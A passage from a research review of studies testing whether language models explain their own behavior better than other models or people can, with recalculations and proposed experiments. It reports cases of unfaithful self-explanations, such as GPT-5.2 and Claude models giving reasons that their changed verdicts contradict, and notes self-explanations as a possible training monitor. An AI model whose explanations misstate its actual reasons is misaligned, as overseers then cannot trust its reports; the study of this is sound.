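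A small calculation shows how little disagreement this requires. Suppose that an explanation lets simulators predict its author correctly 82 percent of the time, whoever the author is, and that the outsider gives the same answer as the target on 98 percent of nearby cases. Suppose also that the simulators rely on the explanation alone and are no better or worse on the cases where the models differ. With two possible answers, a simulator that reads the outsider's explanation predicts the target correctly when it is right about the outsider and the models agree, or wrong about the outsider and the models disagree:

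0.82 × 0.98 + 0.18 × 0.02 ≈ 0.807

That accuracy is 1.3 points below the 82 percent that the target's own explanation would give. The largest measured uplift, 4.3 points of normalized gain for GPT-5, is about 1.2 points of accuracy, so disagreement on 2 cases in 100 would be enough to produce an uplift of that size.

Models from different families probably disagree more often than that. At the medium reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 was right on 60.0 percent of the employee cases and Sonnet 4.5 on 36.8 percent, so they must have given different answers on at least 23 percent of them. If so, it is surprising that the uplift was not larger.

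Simulators may not follow explanations very closely. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models predicted the outputs of small text classifiers, and explanations changed their predictions little. In several datasets, a simulator given only the task and the category names was right more than 70 percent of the time, on a test where always giving the true category would score 50 percent. In one test, which involved using short biographies to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, an explanation that linked "dentist" to words like "teeth" led to the same average score as one that linked it to "professor" and "faculty". These simulators had no explanation of the specific case they were predicting, so the result applies only loosely to the swap. But if the simulators in the swap also relied largely on their own judgment, the uplift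 understates how much the explanations differed.

### Hidden reasoning and facts learned in training

The target may also have had an advantage because only it saw its own reasoning trace. Most of the models in the swap write a hidden trace before they answer. When a model explains its verdict, it can consult this record of how it reached the verdict, but an outsider given the trace could do the same.

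Mayne and colleagues reply that the Gemma 3 models write no hidden trace and still show an uplift, which establishes that a trace is not necessary. However, Gemma's uplift was the smallest of the five, and it fell to 0.8 points (interval 0.1 to 1.4) when they included all the Gemma models instead of only the top three. The Gemma result is also weak evidence of how much the traces contributed in the other families.

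The experiment with reasoning switched off addresses the concern better, because it compares each model with itself. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet both still showed an uplift without a reasoning trace. However, some of the explanations came before the verdict. Such an explanation is itself visible reasoning, and it may have helped produce the verdict it explains. Comparing the uplift for explanations written before and after the verdict would test whether the uplift depends on this.

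The traces do not seem to be more informative to a reader than the explanations. For the Qwen models, whose full traces were available, simulators gained more from the explanations, which averaged 135 words, than from the traces, which averaged 722. The extra length may have made the useful parts harder to find.

Even if an uplift did not come from traces, it could have more than one source. In a footnote to their forum summary of the paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that models might observe their own reasoning, or might simply have learned facts about themselves during training. If GPT-5.2 has learned that it tends to weigh tenure heavily, it can report this without observing its own reasoning. An outsider could learn the same fact from GPT-5.2's answers.

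### Were the panels the same?

The swap is a fair comparison only if equally good simulators read both kinds of explanation. Mayne and colleagues wanted to exclude simulators related to the model that wrote the explanation, in case they favored it, although their check found only marginal signs of such a bias. The paper's main text describes a rule that excludes relatives of both the target and the explainer. The appendix formulas exclude the target's relatives for a self-explanation, but only the outsider's relatives for an outsider's explanation.

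The difference matters because the five simulators are not equally accurate. With an explanation, their average accuracy ranged from 76.9 percent for Qwen3-32B to 84.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. When the target is a Qwen model, the formulas exclude Qwen3-32B from the simulators given the target's own explanation, and the other four average 81.2 percent. The simulators given the outsiders' explanations include Qwen3-32B and often leave out a stronger one, so they average about 80.0 percent.

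The self-explanation would then start 1.2 points ahead before anyone compared the explanations. If both conditions share one baseline, as the formulas imply, that lead adds about 4 points of normalized gain, more than Qwen's uplift of 3.0. For Gemma, the same estimate is about 1 point, out of an uplift of 1.7.

For GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the bias is in the opposite direction, because the panel for the self-explanation lacks a strong simulator. These effects roughly cancel across the five families, so they cannot explain the average uplift of 2.8 points. But they could explain much of the variation between families, and they weaken the Gemma result that the reply about hidden reasoning depends on.

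These are rough estimates from each simulator's average over all targets. The bias could reverse if the researchers calculated a separate baseline for each panel, and it would disappear if they applied the rule in the main text to both conditions.

### The missing control

Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that cannot be derived from a model's inputs and outputs. Testing this would require another model that has been given those inputs and outputs, but in the swap the other model was given no information about the target, not even that it existed.

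A better control would give Sonnet 4.5 some of GPT-5.2's verdicts on other employees, say a few dozen, and ask it to explain why GPT-5.2 predicted that this employee would leave. Simulators would read either this explanation or GPT-5.2's own and predict GPT-5.2's verdict on the counterfactual. The verdicts given to Sonnet 4.5 would have to exclude the one on the counterfactual, or its explanation could reveal the answer. GPT-5.2 should also write an explanation with access to the same verdicts, so that both models have the same evidence.

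If Sonnet's explanation worked as well as GPT-5.2's, another model could provide the information in the self-explanation. If GPT-5.2's explanation worked better, the case for privileged access would be much stronger, but a close relative of GPT-5.2 would also have to do worse before we could rule out resemblance between models as the reason.

Babu and colleagues come closest to this design, though their models described preferences instead of explaining single answers. They listed a target's choices on 90 questions and had both the target and another model write a 500-word description of whoever had made those choices. The target was not told that the choices were its own. Other models then read one of the descriptions and answered 110 different questions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their agreement with the target's answers was 0.747 with the target's description and 0.739 with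 the other model's.

Who wrote the description made almost no difference, but neither description was useful. Without one, the models' answers matched the target's at 0.863. The 90 questions were a poor source because models often changed their choices on them when the options were swapped. Babu and colleagues repeated the test with questions that drew more stable choices, and had a fresh copy of the target read the descriptions. Its answers matched the target's at 0.852 with the target's own description, 0.846 with the outsider's, and 0.979 with neither.

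If two descriptions both do harm, a tie between them is weak evidence that other models explain the target as well as it explains itself. But readers can follow a good description. Babu and colleagues gave a model an explicit policy of about 150 words and had it describe itself while following the policy. The description moved other models toward that model's choices by 0.185, nearly as much as the policy itself did (0.198).

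Li and colleagues and Guo and colleagues did train other models on data about a target model, and found that the target itself, or a copy of it, usually explained the target better. But the explanations were descriptions of internal features or short statements about what a change would do, and the researchers scored them against measurements. These studies do not show whether the target writes a better explanation for someone who must use it to predict the target's behavior.

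### How much the author matters

Most of the benefit of an explanation does not depend on who wrote it. An outsider's explanation produced between 88 percent (GPT-5) and 95 percent (Gemma 3) of the gain from the target's own explanation. The target's own explanation raised accuracy by about 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points more than an outsider's did, which is at most about one more correct prediction in 80.

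One likely reason is that explanations correct simulators' general tendency to expect too many changes. When the target kept its verdict, GPT-OSS-20B wrongly predicted a change in 35.4 percent of cases without an explanation and 18.2 percent with one. Explanations reduced the same bias in each of the other four simulators. A reader who sees arguments for a verdict is likely to expect it to survive a small edit, and arguments from another model that reached the same verdict may work just as well. A control with no information about any particular model, such as a note that most small edits leave the verdict unchanged, would measure how much of the gain comes from correcting this bias.

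Explanations that fail are far more common than explanations for which it matters which model wrote them. Mayne and colleagues call a self-explanation egregiously unfaithful when all five simulators predict the wrong verdict after reading it. This happened in 15.1 percent of cases for Qwen 3 0.6B, 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2, 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.2's explanations, the simulators were wrong about 18 percent of the time on average, so the cases that misled all five account for roughly 40 percent of their errors.

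In a Moral Machines dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the car should not actively redirect harm. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which contradicted its explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, giving her executive job as the main reason. It changed its prediction when she was described as Black and divorced, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status.

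Such cases were not typical of the failures. In the income data, changing race, sex or age made an egregious failure no more likely than usual, while changing education made it 1.6 times as likely. In the breast cancer data, the largest increase came from changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy, which made an egregious failure 1.83 times as likely.

The label may also overstate how often explanations mislead, because it applies whenever all five simulators were wrong after reading the explanation. That includes any cases they would have got wrong without it, and any in which the target's answer varied between runs.

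## Whether the model, another model or a human makes best use of the same explanation

Researchers can also give the same explanation from the target model to the target itself, another model and a person, and have each predict the target's answers. The explanation might improve the target's predictions the most, or the least if the target can already predict its answers well without it. Most studies have compared only two kinds of predictor at a time, usually to find out whether a cheap model can replace paid annotators.

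### How people read GPT-4's explanations

Chen and colleagues hired annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept those who answered at least 9 of 11 test questions correctly. Each annotator read the target's answer and explanation for a yes-or-no question from StrategyQA, a dataset of general-knowledge questions that take several steps to answer. The annotator then inferred the target's answer to a related question that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote.

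Annotators disagreed about which other answers they could predict from an explanation. In one case, the model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some thought this was enough to predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because it showed that the model compares lifespans. Others thought it was not, because the explanation gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

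The researchers therefore redefined the task as logical entailment. Annotators decided whether the explanation implied an answer to the new question, and the researchers dropped the question if it did not. Annotators had to accept the target model's claims, even false ones, and use their own general knowledge for anything the explanation left out. If the model had claimed that omnivores can use chopsticks, annotators should expect it to think that pigs can.

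The explanations implied an answer to about 59 percent of the new questions. On those, the answer the annotators inferred matched GPT-4's actual answer 81.1 percent of the time when GPT-4 had reasoned before answering and 83.9 percent when it had explained its answer afterwards. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 77.3 and 76.8 percent. These scores exclude the questions the annotators found unpredictable, and if they had guessed at random on those, they would have been right about GPT-4 roughly 69 percent of the time overall.

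The annotators did rely on the explanations. When the researchers made models justify the answer they had not chosen, the share of correct predictions fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent, well below chance. But the annotators could not tell which explanations would help them. Their ratings of how plausible an explanation was barely correlated (about 0.02) with how well it predicted the model's behavior, although they agreed moderately with each other (about 0.38).

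### A model that read its own explanations

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 make the same inferences and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Between annotators | Annotators and GPT-4 | Annotators and GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.504 | 0.486 | 0.339 |
| Choosing the more helpful of two replies to an online post | 0.265 | 0.296 | 0.058 |

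GPT-4 agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, although agreement was fairly low on the second dataset. The paper then used GPT-4 in place of human readers for that whole dataset. GPT-4 was also one of the two target models, so in half of that experiment it was predicting its own behavior, though the paper does not present it that way.

GPT-4's predictions from its own explanations were right 93.0 percent of the time when the explanation came before the answer and 91.5 percent when it came after. Its predictions from GPT-3.5's explanations were right 86.3 and 85.2 percent of the time. Most of this average gap of 6.5 points probably reflects better explanations rather than GPT-4 understanding itself best, because the human readers of StrategyQA also did 5.5 points better with GPT-4's explanations than with GPT-3.5's. The remaining point is too small to interpret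 across two different datasets.

The StrategyQA predictions may allow a better test, since people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all read explanations and both models' answers were being predicted. The published results include only how often the readers agreed with one another. Each reader's accuracy in predicting each model would show whether either model was unusually good at predicting itself.

### Readers with and without the explanation

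In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 student volunteers predict GPT-4's answers in two phases. In the first, the volunteers saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and guessed GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In the second, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. Each time, they had to choose yes or no, rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and briefly justify the guess. The instructions told them to predict the answer of a "robot" and to ignore their own opinion.

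The researchers used seven kinds of follow-up question. Three models wrote one kind each, and the other four came from specific changes to the original question. One of these changed an assumption behind the question. For example, after GPT-4 answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, the follow-up was about Oscars modified to match the pins' size, shape and weight.

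| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 70B | 58% | 58% |
| Changes an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term ("car" becomes "sports car") | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a quantity word ("all birds" becomes "some birds") | 82% | 84% |
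| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The explanations raised the participants' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 but produced only about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. The participants did best when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the follow-up, but sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. One participant reasoned that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

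### People against two models

Hong and Roth gave the same task to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 as targets. The explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 31 points and GPT-4.1's by about 15, averaged over the targets and both kinds of explanation.

These gains are not comparable with the 2 points for people, because the models could decline to guess and the researchers counted each refusal as an error. GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted about half of the questions about GPT-4 without an explanation and about 84 percent with one. Accuracy on attempted questions rose only from about 84 percent to about 86 percent with step-by-step explanations, so much of the measured gain came from the models attempting more questions.

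A fairer comparison gives the models half credit for each refusal, which is what a coin flip would earn on average. The table shows the results with GPT-4 as the target, averaged over the seven kinds of question and both kinds of explanation.

| Reader | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.4% | 63.4% | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.6% | 82.3% | 14.7 |
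| GPT-4.1 | 72.4% | 81.2% | 8.8 |

Both models still gained far more than the people did, but the people answered questions about only 50 original items, while the models answered a larger set. On the questions both answered, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human guess about 60 percent of the time in each phase, and GPT-4.1 about 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for coin flips. Models that agree with people so little are poor substitutes for them, even if they predict the target better.

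GPT-3.5 Turbo reading GPT-3.5's explanations is at least close to self-simulation, and GPT-4.1 is a later relative of GPT-4. The same scoring gives these accuracies with an explanation:

| | Target: GPT-3.5 | Target: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reader: GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.1% | 82.3% |
| Reader: GPT-4.1 | 71.2% | 81.2% |

Treating each reader and its relative as one model, the two-way formula gives:

advantage = ½ × [(71.1 − 71.2) + (81.2 − 82.3)] = −0.6 points

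Neither reader predicted its own relative better than the other reader did, so the data give no sign that a model reads its own family's explanations especially well. The estimate is rough, because the advantage from sharing a family was −3.6 points for step-by-step reasoning but +2.4 for explanations written after the answer, and a few rows of the published results for the second kind list more correct predictions than attempts.

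### Simulators from the target's own family

Mayne and colleagues looked for such a family effect because earlier research had found that models acting as judges favor their own writing. Four of their five simulators were also targets, so each of these models sometimes read its own explanation.

The Gemma simulator appeared to gain more from the explanations of Gemma models than from those of other targets. Neither OpenAI simulator showed this pattern with GPT-5 models, and the Gemini simulator gained relatively little from the explanations of Gemini 3 models. The researchers judged this from charts and reported no statistical test. They considered any bias toward related models marginal, and found that all five simulators ranked the 18 targets in a similar order (0.75 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings).

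If models were generally good at interpreting themselves, the simulators from all three companies should have shown it. The results were positive for one company, negative for another and null for the third, so they look more like peculiarities of particular models. The researchers did not calculate a self-prediction advantage from the cases in which a simulator read its own explanation, but their data would allow it.

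A simulator's general ability mattered much more than its model family. Explanations reduced the share of cases in which Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change from 38.8 to 20.4 percent. Gemini 3 Flash's share fell less, from 17.2 to 11.8 percent.

Even capable outside readers can differ widely in how much they gain from the same explanations. In their later test with encyclopedia passages, Hong and Roth gave two models the same step-by-step explanations, written by Llama 3 8B. The share of exactly correct predictions rose by 24.0 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and by 17.9 for DeepSeek-R1.

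### Filling in what the explanation leaves out

An explanation rarely contains everything a reader needs to predict the next answer, so annotators were told to fill the gaps with human knowledge. This can produce errors that don't come from flaws in the explanation. Suppose the target's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, but the target doesn't treat pigs as omnivores. It will answer that pigs cannot use chopsticks, which is consistent with its explanation, but a human reader will predict the opposite. Chen and colleagues accepted these errors because finding out what the model treats as true for every question would take too long.

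The target would not make that mistake if it read its own explanation, because it would supply its own belief about pigs. It could therefore predict itself better than an equally careful outsider, even if it had no ability to observe its own reasoning. A second model with the same beliefs would do just as well, so the advantage comes from having the target's beliefs.

The effect should be largest where answers depend on a lot of unstated knowledge. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared news summaries with medical suggestions, both written by GPT-4 Turbo. They checked how many of the points in each explanation reappeared in the model's output on a similar input. On average, 81 to 89 percent did for summaries, but only 51 to 59 percent did for medical suggestions. In their example, a user has chest pain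 during exercise, and a model might suggest a longer warm-up. If the user also mentions recently starting a high-caffeine supplement, the model might attribute the pain to the caffeine. An explanation of the first answer would not mention caffeine, so a reader would have to guess how the model connects it to chest pain.

### Already knowing the answer

The target may also gain less than others from its explanation, because it can predict some of its own answers without one. Of two outside models tested on Hong and Roth's questions with added facts, the one that was more accurate without explanations gained less from them. Step-by-step explanations by GPT-4 raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 60.3 to 81.8 percent, with refusals counted as errors, and GPT-4.1's from 82.2 to 83.2 percent.

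The gain in accuracy from an explanation is a poor measure of who understands it best. A model that already predicts itself with 95 percent accuracy can gain at most 5 points, while another model or a human that starts at 60 percent may gain 20 and still reach only 80 percent. Dividing by the largest possible gain, as Mayne and colleagues do, only partly solves this, because the last few errors may come from random variation that no explanation can help predict.

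An explanation can also make a good predictor worse, as Karvonen and colleagues found with their strongest simulators. A target model that already predicts itself well might be misled just as easily by a mistaken explanation of its own behavior.

### A test with three readers

No study appears to have given the same explanation and the same counterfactual inputs to the target, another model and people, and reported how often each predicted the target correctly. Limpijankit and colleagues had both student annotators and GPT-4 Turbo go through GPT-4 Turbo's explanations, but the readers could see the model's new output and only checked whether it matched. The missing test could work as follows:

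1. Two models of similar ability from different families, A and B, each answer a set of questions and explain their answers. Researchers then run each model many times on counterfactual versions of the questions to find its most common answer.
2. The counterfactuals come from a source that none of the readers wrote, such as real records that differ in one or two features.
3. A, B and a group of people read A's explanations and predict A's answers. The same readers then do this for B. Each model starts a new conversation, so that neither can see its earlier reasoning.
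4. Every reader predicts some answers without the explanation and others with it. Random assignment decides which, so that nobody sees the same question twice.
5. Every reader must choose an answer. None may decline.

The accuracy of A and B with the explanation shows which model makes the better prediction from the same evidence. To find out which gets more from the text, researchers would compare the gains:

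difference in gains = (target with − target without) − (other model with − other model without)

The invented figures below show two possible results for the same starting accuracies.

| Reader | Without explanation | With explanation, result 1 | With explanation, result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 80% | 83% | 90% |
| Other model | 70% | 80% | 76% |
| People | 62% | 70% | 66% |

In result 1, the target gains 3 points from the explanation and the other model gains 10, a difference of −7, so the target's lead shrinks from 10 points to 3. The explanation contains much of the information that gave the target its lead, so the other model can use it too. In result 2, the target gains 10 points and the other model gains 6, a difference of +4, so the lead grows from 10 points to 14. The explanation is then most useful to the target, which shares its unstated assumptions. If shared assumptions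 are the whole reason, a close relative of the target, such as a version trained with a different random seed, should gain about as much as the target does.

A reader can sometimes predict the target model's answer by answering the question itself, without using the explanation. Subtracting each reader's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with it corrects for this shortcut in the same way for all three readers. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) instead filters the questions. To train models to explain themselves better, it keeps only the model-written counterfactuals on which the simulator and the target disagree about the right answer, so the simulator has to rely on the explanation. This filter would be unfair in a test with three readers, because the target almost never disagrees with itself and could still use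 the shortcut after the others had lost it.

The test would need many human judgments. With 700 independent predictions per reader and condition, as in the study of 28 volunteers, the standard error of a difference in gains is about 3.7 points, so a true difference of 4 points could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points would take about 4,200 predictions per reader and condition. Models can easily make that many, but people would have to make 8,400 judgments about each target.

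## Whether self-predictions follow the model when its behavior changes

Most of the tests so far keep the target model fixed and vary the simulator or the explanation. Researchers can also change the target's behavior through further training and see whether its self-predictions change too. They should if the model computes them from its current weights. If it relies instead on facts it learned earlier, such as that it tends to follow hints, those facts will be out of date.

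Suppose retraining changes a model's answers to 20 of 100 questions. A simulator that predicted the old model perfectly now gets 80 right, while one that computes its predictions from the new weights could get all 100 right. The two differ only on the 20 changed questions, so researchers count how often predictions on those questions match the new answers and how often they match the old ones.

Testing whether a model's self-predictions change with its behavior can rule out outdated knowledge as their source. The test can't distinguish privileged access from the predictor's resemblance to the model it predicts, because a model that simply answers the question will also give its new answer after retraining.

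### Retraining GPT-4o on Claude's answers

Binder and colleagues ran this test on the version of GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself. They fine-tuned it again on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ordinary prompts, such as requests to name the next country in a list. The new examples contained no questions about what the model would say. They used another model's answers instead of random ones so that the new behavior would still be sensible.

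The retraining also changed GPT-4o's answers to prompts that were not among the 1,000. In the paper's illustration, the model used to continue a list of countries with "Somalia" but now continues it with "China". If asked to predict the second character of its answer, it should now say "h" instead of "o".

On prompts where GPT-4o's answer had changed, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent of the time. GPT-4's results were similar, and GPT-3.5's were weak.

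At least 43 percent of GPT-4o's predictions matched neither version. Its accuracy was also well below the 49.4 percent it reached before retraining. The two figures are not directly comparable, though, because the prompts on which retraining changes an answer are probably ones where the model was already unsure.

Fine-tuning can make a model's answers more repetitive, and repetitive answers are easier to predict. Binder and colleagues controlled for this by resampling the test prompts so that always guessing the most common answer would score equally well before and after fine-tuning. The model still predicted its new behavior better than its old behavior.

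They call the evidence indirect because this experiment had no outside predictor. They argue that a different model, given the same 1,000 examples, would probably not have changed in the same way on new prompts. That is plausible, but they did not train a second model to test it.

When the researchers used more than 1,000 examples to change the models' behavior, the models lost their ability to predict it. Early tests suggested that mixing self-prediction examples into the retraining would preserve more of this ability, but the researchers left them out to keep the experiment simple.

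### Training on explanations that go out of date

Guo and colleagues did mix the two kinds of training, in a larger study that includes their comparison of a target model with its sibling. They started from the problem that training a model to explain itself also changes its behavior, so as training continues, explanations written beforehand come to describe an earlier version of the model.

Their main task is the hint task on multiple-choice exam questions. A correct explanation states whether the answer would change without the hint and gives the letter the model would then choose. While Qwen3-8B trained on explanations of the original Qwen's behavior, a penalty discouraged it from drifting away from the original's answers:

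loss = error on the explanations + λ × drift from the original answers

The penalty, whose strength λ was 1 in the main experiments, reduces the drift but does not eliminate it. Suppose the original Qwen answers A with the hint and B without it, so the training example reads "would change to B". After training, the model may answer B in both cases. The accurate explanation would then be "would not change", which contradicts the training example.

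Guo and colleagues use two scores:

- Behavioral match is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer with the hint and also the same answer without it.
- Explanation match is the share of questions on which the predicted explanation is exactly right, including the letter.

Guo and colleagues calculate explanation match twice, once against the original model's behavior, which the training examples describe, and once against the trained model's current behavior. For Qwen3-8B, the match was 78.5 percent with the original model and about 88 percent with the trained model. They call this pattern introspective coupling.

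The whole gap comes from questions where the two models' true explanations differ. The table gives the share of those questions on which the trained model's prediction matched its own behavior. A model that had learned its training examples perfectly would score zero.

| Task | Cue that the researchers remove | Behavior to predict | Prediction fits the model's own behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | A suggested answer | The letter chosen | 79% |
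| Personal disputes posted on Reddit | An instruction that frames the story | Whether the writer was in the wrong | 82% |
| Harmless and harmful requests | A description of the user's role, such as sex-education teacher | Whether the model refuses | 63% |

The refusal task is harder because the model writes a free-form reply, which a second model then classifies as a refusal or not. The stated role also rarely made Qwen switch to refusing, so the training data had almost no such cases and Qwen never learned to predict them.

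### Checks on the result

Before training, Qwen explained itself correctly only 14 to 18 percent of the time when shown a few examples in the prompt.

A trained model might score well by drifting toward behavior that is easy to describe, such as never changing its answer. Guo and colleagues found that the proportion of changed answers stayed about the same, and that the trained model did well on both changed and unchanged answers. The sibling predicted the target only as accurately as the target had predicted the original Qwen, so the new behavior was no easier to learn.

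The result also held for Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B on the exam questions.

Whether the model's explanations followed its changed behavior depended on the penalty. Without the penalty, the model's behavioral match with the original fell to about 54 percent during training, compared with 86 percent with it, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one. Even a weak penalty, with λ at about 0.005, was enough to make the explanations fit the trained model better again.

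None of these checks shows whether the behavior or the explanations changed first. The behavior drifted as a side effect of training on explanations, so it may have moved toward them. A model that has wrongly learned to say it would choose C without the hint might start choosing C, and its scores would look the same as if it had noticed a change in its behavior and reported it. To show that explanations follow behavior, something other than training on explanations has to change the behavior.

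### Behavior learned from other training

Guo and colleagues tested this by adding training data that affects only behavior. They wrote exam questions in invented jargon, such as which "microphase label" to give a "sorvian crystal specimen", and trained Qwen to give particular answers. They gave Qwen explanation training only on the ordinary exam questions.

The model then explained its behavior on the nonsense questions correctly 90.5 percent of the time. On new nonsense questions, for which it had seen no answers or explanations, it was right 79.8 percent of the time. It nearly always followed the hint on these questions, so being right mostly meant naming the letter it would have chosen without one. Its choices were spread almost evenly over the four letters, so guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time. A copy with the same explanation training that had never seen the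 nonsense questions predicted the model's behavior on them only at chance.

In four further experiments, the researchers mixed explanation training with data more like what developers use: real chatbot conversations, warm and empathetic replies that make models more sycophantic, general web text, and blunt refusals of harmful requests. All four kinds of data changed the behavior that the model had learned to explain. Each time, the model's explanations matched its new behavior better than they matched the original model's behavior. They also matched the new behavior better than the explanations of a model given only explanation training did.

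These experiments are better evidence than the main experiment, because the extra data changed the behavior and the explanations changed to match. Guo and colleagues suggest that such explanations could give developers an easy way to monitor unintended changes during training. They acknowledge that they trained and tested each model on a single type of cue, so the method may not work for open-ended questions about why a model did something.

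### How accurate the training explanations must be

One experiment tested the hypothesis that explanations follow behavior only if the training examples stay close enough to what the model currently does. The examples were rewritten at every training step so that a fixed share described the model's current behavior correctly and the rest named a random wrong answer. When at least 70 percent were correct, the model's explanations fitted its own behavior better than the original model's. At 60 percent or less, its explanations described neither model well.

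Its behavioral match with the original model stayed at about 50 percent throughout. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model needs to stay close to the explanations it trains on, and that staying close to its original self matters less. But the correct examples in this experiment described the current model, so a model that only learned from them would also have described itself. The experiment measures how many wrong examples the training can tolerate, and gives less evidence about how outdated a fixed set of examples can become.

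The 70 percent threshold also depends on the setup. This experiment used five times the usual learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, because wrong examples did little harm at the usual rate. In another experiment, Qwen was trained entirely on explanations of Llama's behavior, only 53 percent of which were right about Qwen, while the penalty kept its answers close to the original Qwen's. Its explanations still matched its own behavior better than they matched Llama's or the original Qwen's, though their accuracy fell from 88 to 69 percent.

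The Llama experiment is hard to explain if the model learns only from examples. Nearly half of the examples were wrong about Qwen, yet Qwen predicted its own behavior better than that of the model the examples described. Guo and colleagues count this as evidence for privileged access. A model that answers each question itself, with and without the hint, would produce the same result.

Guo and colleagues write in their conference abstract that the coupling occurs only when the examples remain similar enough to the model's behavior. Two results in the full paper do not fit this account. Raising the learning rate made the model drift further from the original, and therefore from its examples, yet the gap in favor of its own behavior grew. Training only a set of added weights instead of the whole model made the behavior drift less, but the gap disappeared unless that set was fairly large. Guo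 and colleagues consider it an open question when the coupling occurs.

### Reporting random decision weights

Guo and colleagues tested predictions about individual questions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models a new rule that they could not have known in advance, then tested whether the models could report the general rule behind their choices.

They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five respects, such as floor space and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100, and the character always prefers the option with the higher score:

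score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each x is the option's value on one attribute, and each w is that attribute's weight. Because the weights are random, Macbeth is as likely to prefer a low ceiling as a high one.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each of 100 characters. The training data never stated how heavily the characters weighted each attribute. The researchers then had the models make new choices for the characters, and estimated from these choices how heavily the models weighted each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without letting it state a choice first.

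A second round of training gave the models correct reports for half of the characters, and the models were tested on the other half. The models were also tested on 100 new characters whose preferences had not been trained, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, so they had to rely on their own ideas of what these characters would want. The table gives correlations.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
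|---|---|---|
| Weights in use and the random weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports by the original model and the weights the fine-tuned model uses | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports and weights in use, after training on choices only | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports and weights in use, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

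This also tests whether self-reports follow a change in behavior. The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the new weights, so the models could not have guessed those weights from common sense. After the models were trained on choices alone, their reports matched the new weights moderately well. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result they know of for people reporting their own decision weights is about 0.80, close to what the models achieved after the second round of training.

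The improvement on new characters suggests that the second round taught more than the weights of particular characters. But common sense helps in estimating the weights, since most people have similar ideas about what makes a good cereal. The training may have taught the models to express those ideas better on a scale from −100 to 100. Another model with similar ideas might have reported GPT-4o's weights equally well, but the experiment did not include such a model.

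### Whether training also writes a self-description

All these experiments change the model by training it, and this may also change what the model has stored about itself. A model trained on Macbeth's choices might store something like "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" and retrieve it when asked. Its report would then be accurate and up to date, even though the model had not examined how it makes the choice. *Can LLMs Introspect?* raises this objection to the decision-weight experiments, and Plunkett and colleagues raise a version of it themselves, noting that the training may have instilled a disposition to report the weights accurately.

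The objection weakens the whole test. Stored knowledge goes stale only if the change to the model leaves it alone, and fine-tuning might not.

Research on simpler traits makes this plausible. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to prefer risky gambles or write insecure code, without ever describing the behavior to them. The models could then describe it when asked, for example, whether they preferred risk or safety. The researchers obtained nearly the same self-reports by adding one fixed list of numbers to the original model's internal state. For insecure code, the fine-tuned model described itself correctly 85 percent of the time, compared with 76 to 87 percent for the original model with the added numbers, depending on how the researchers chose them.

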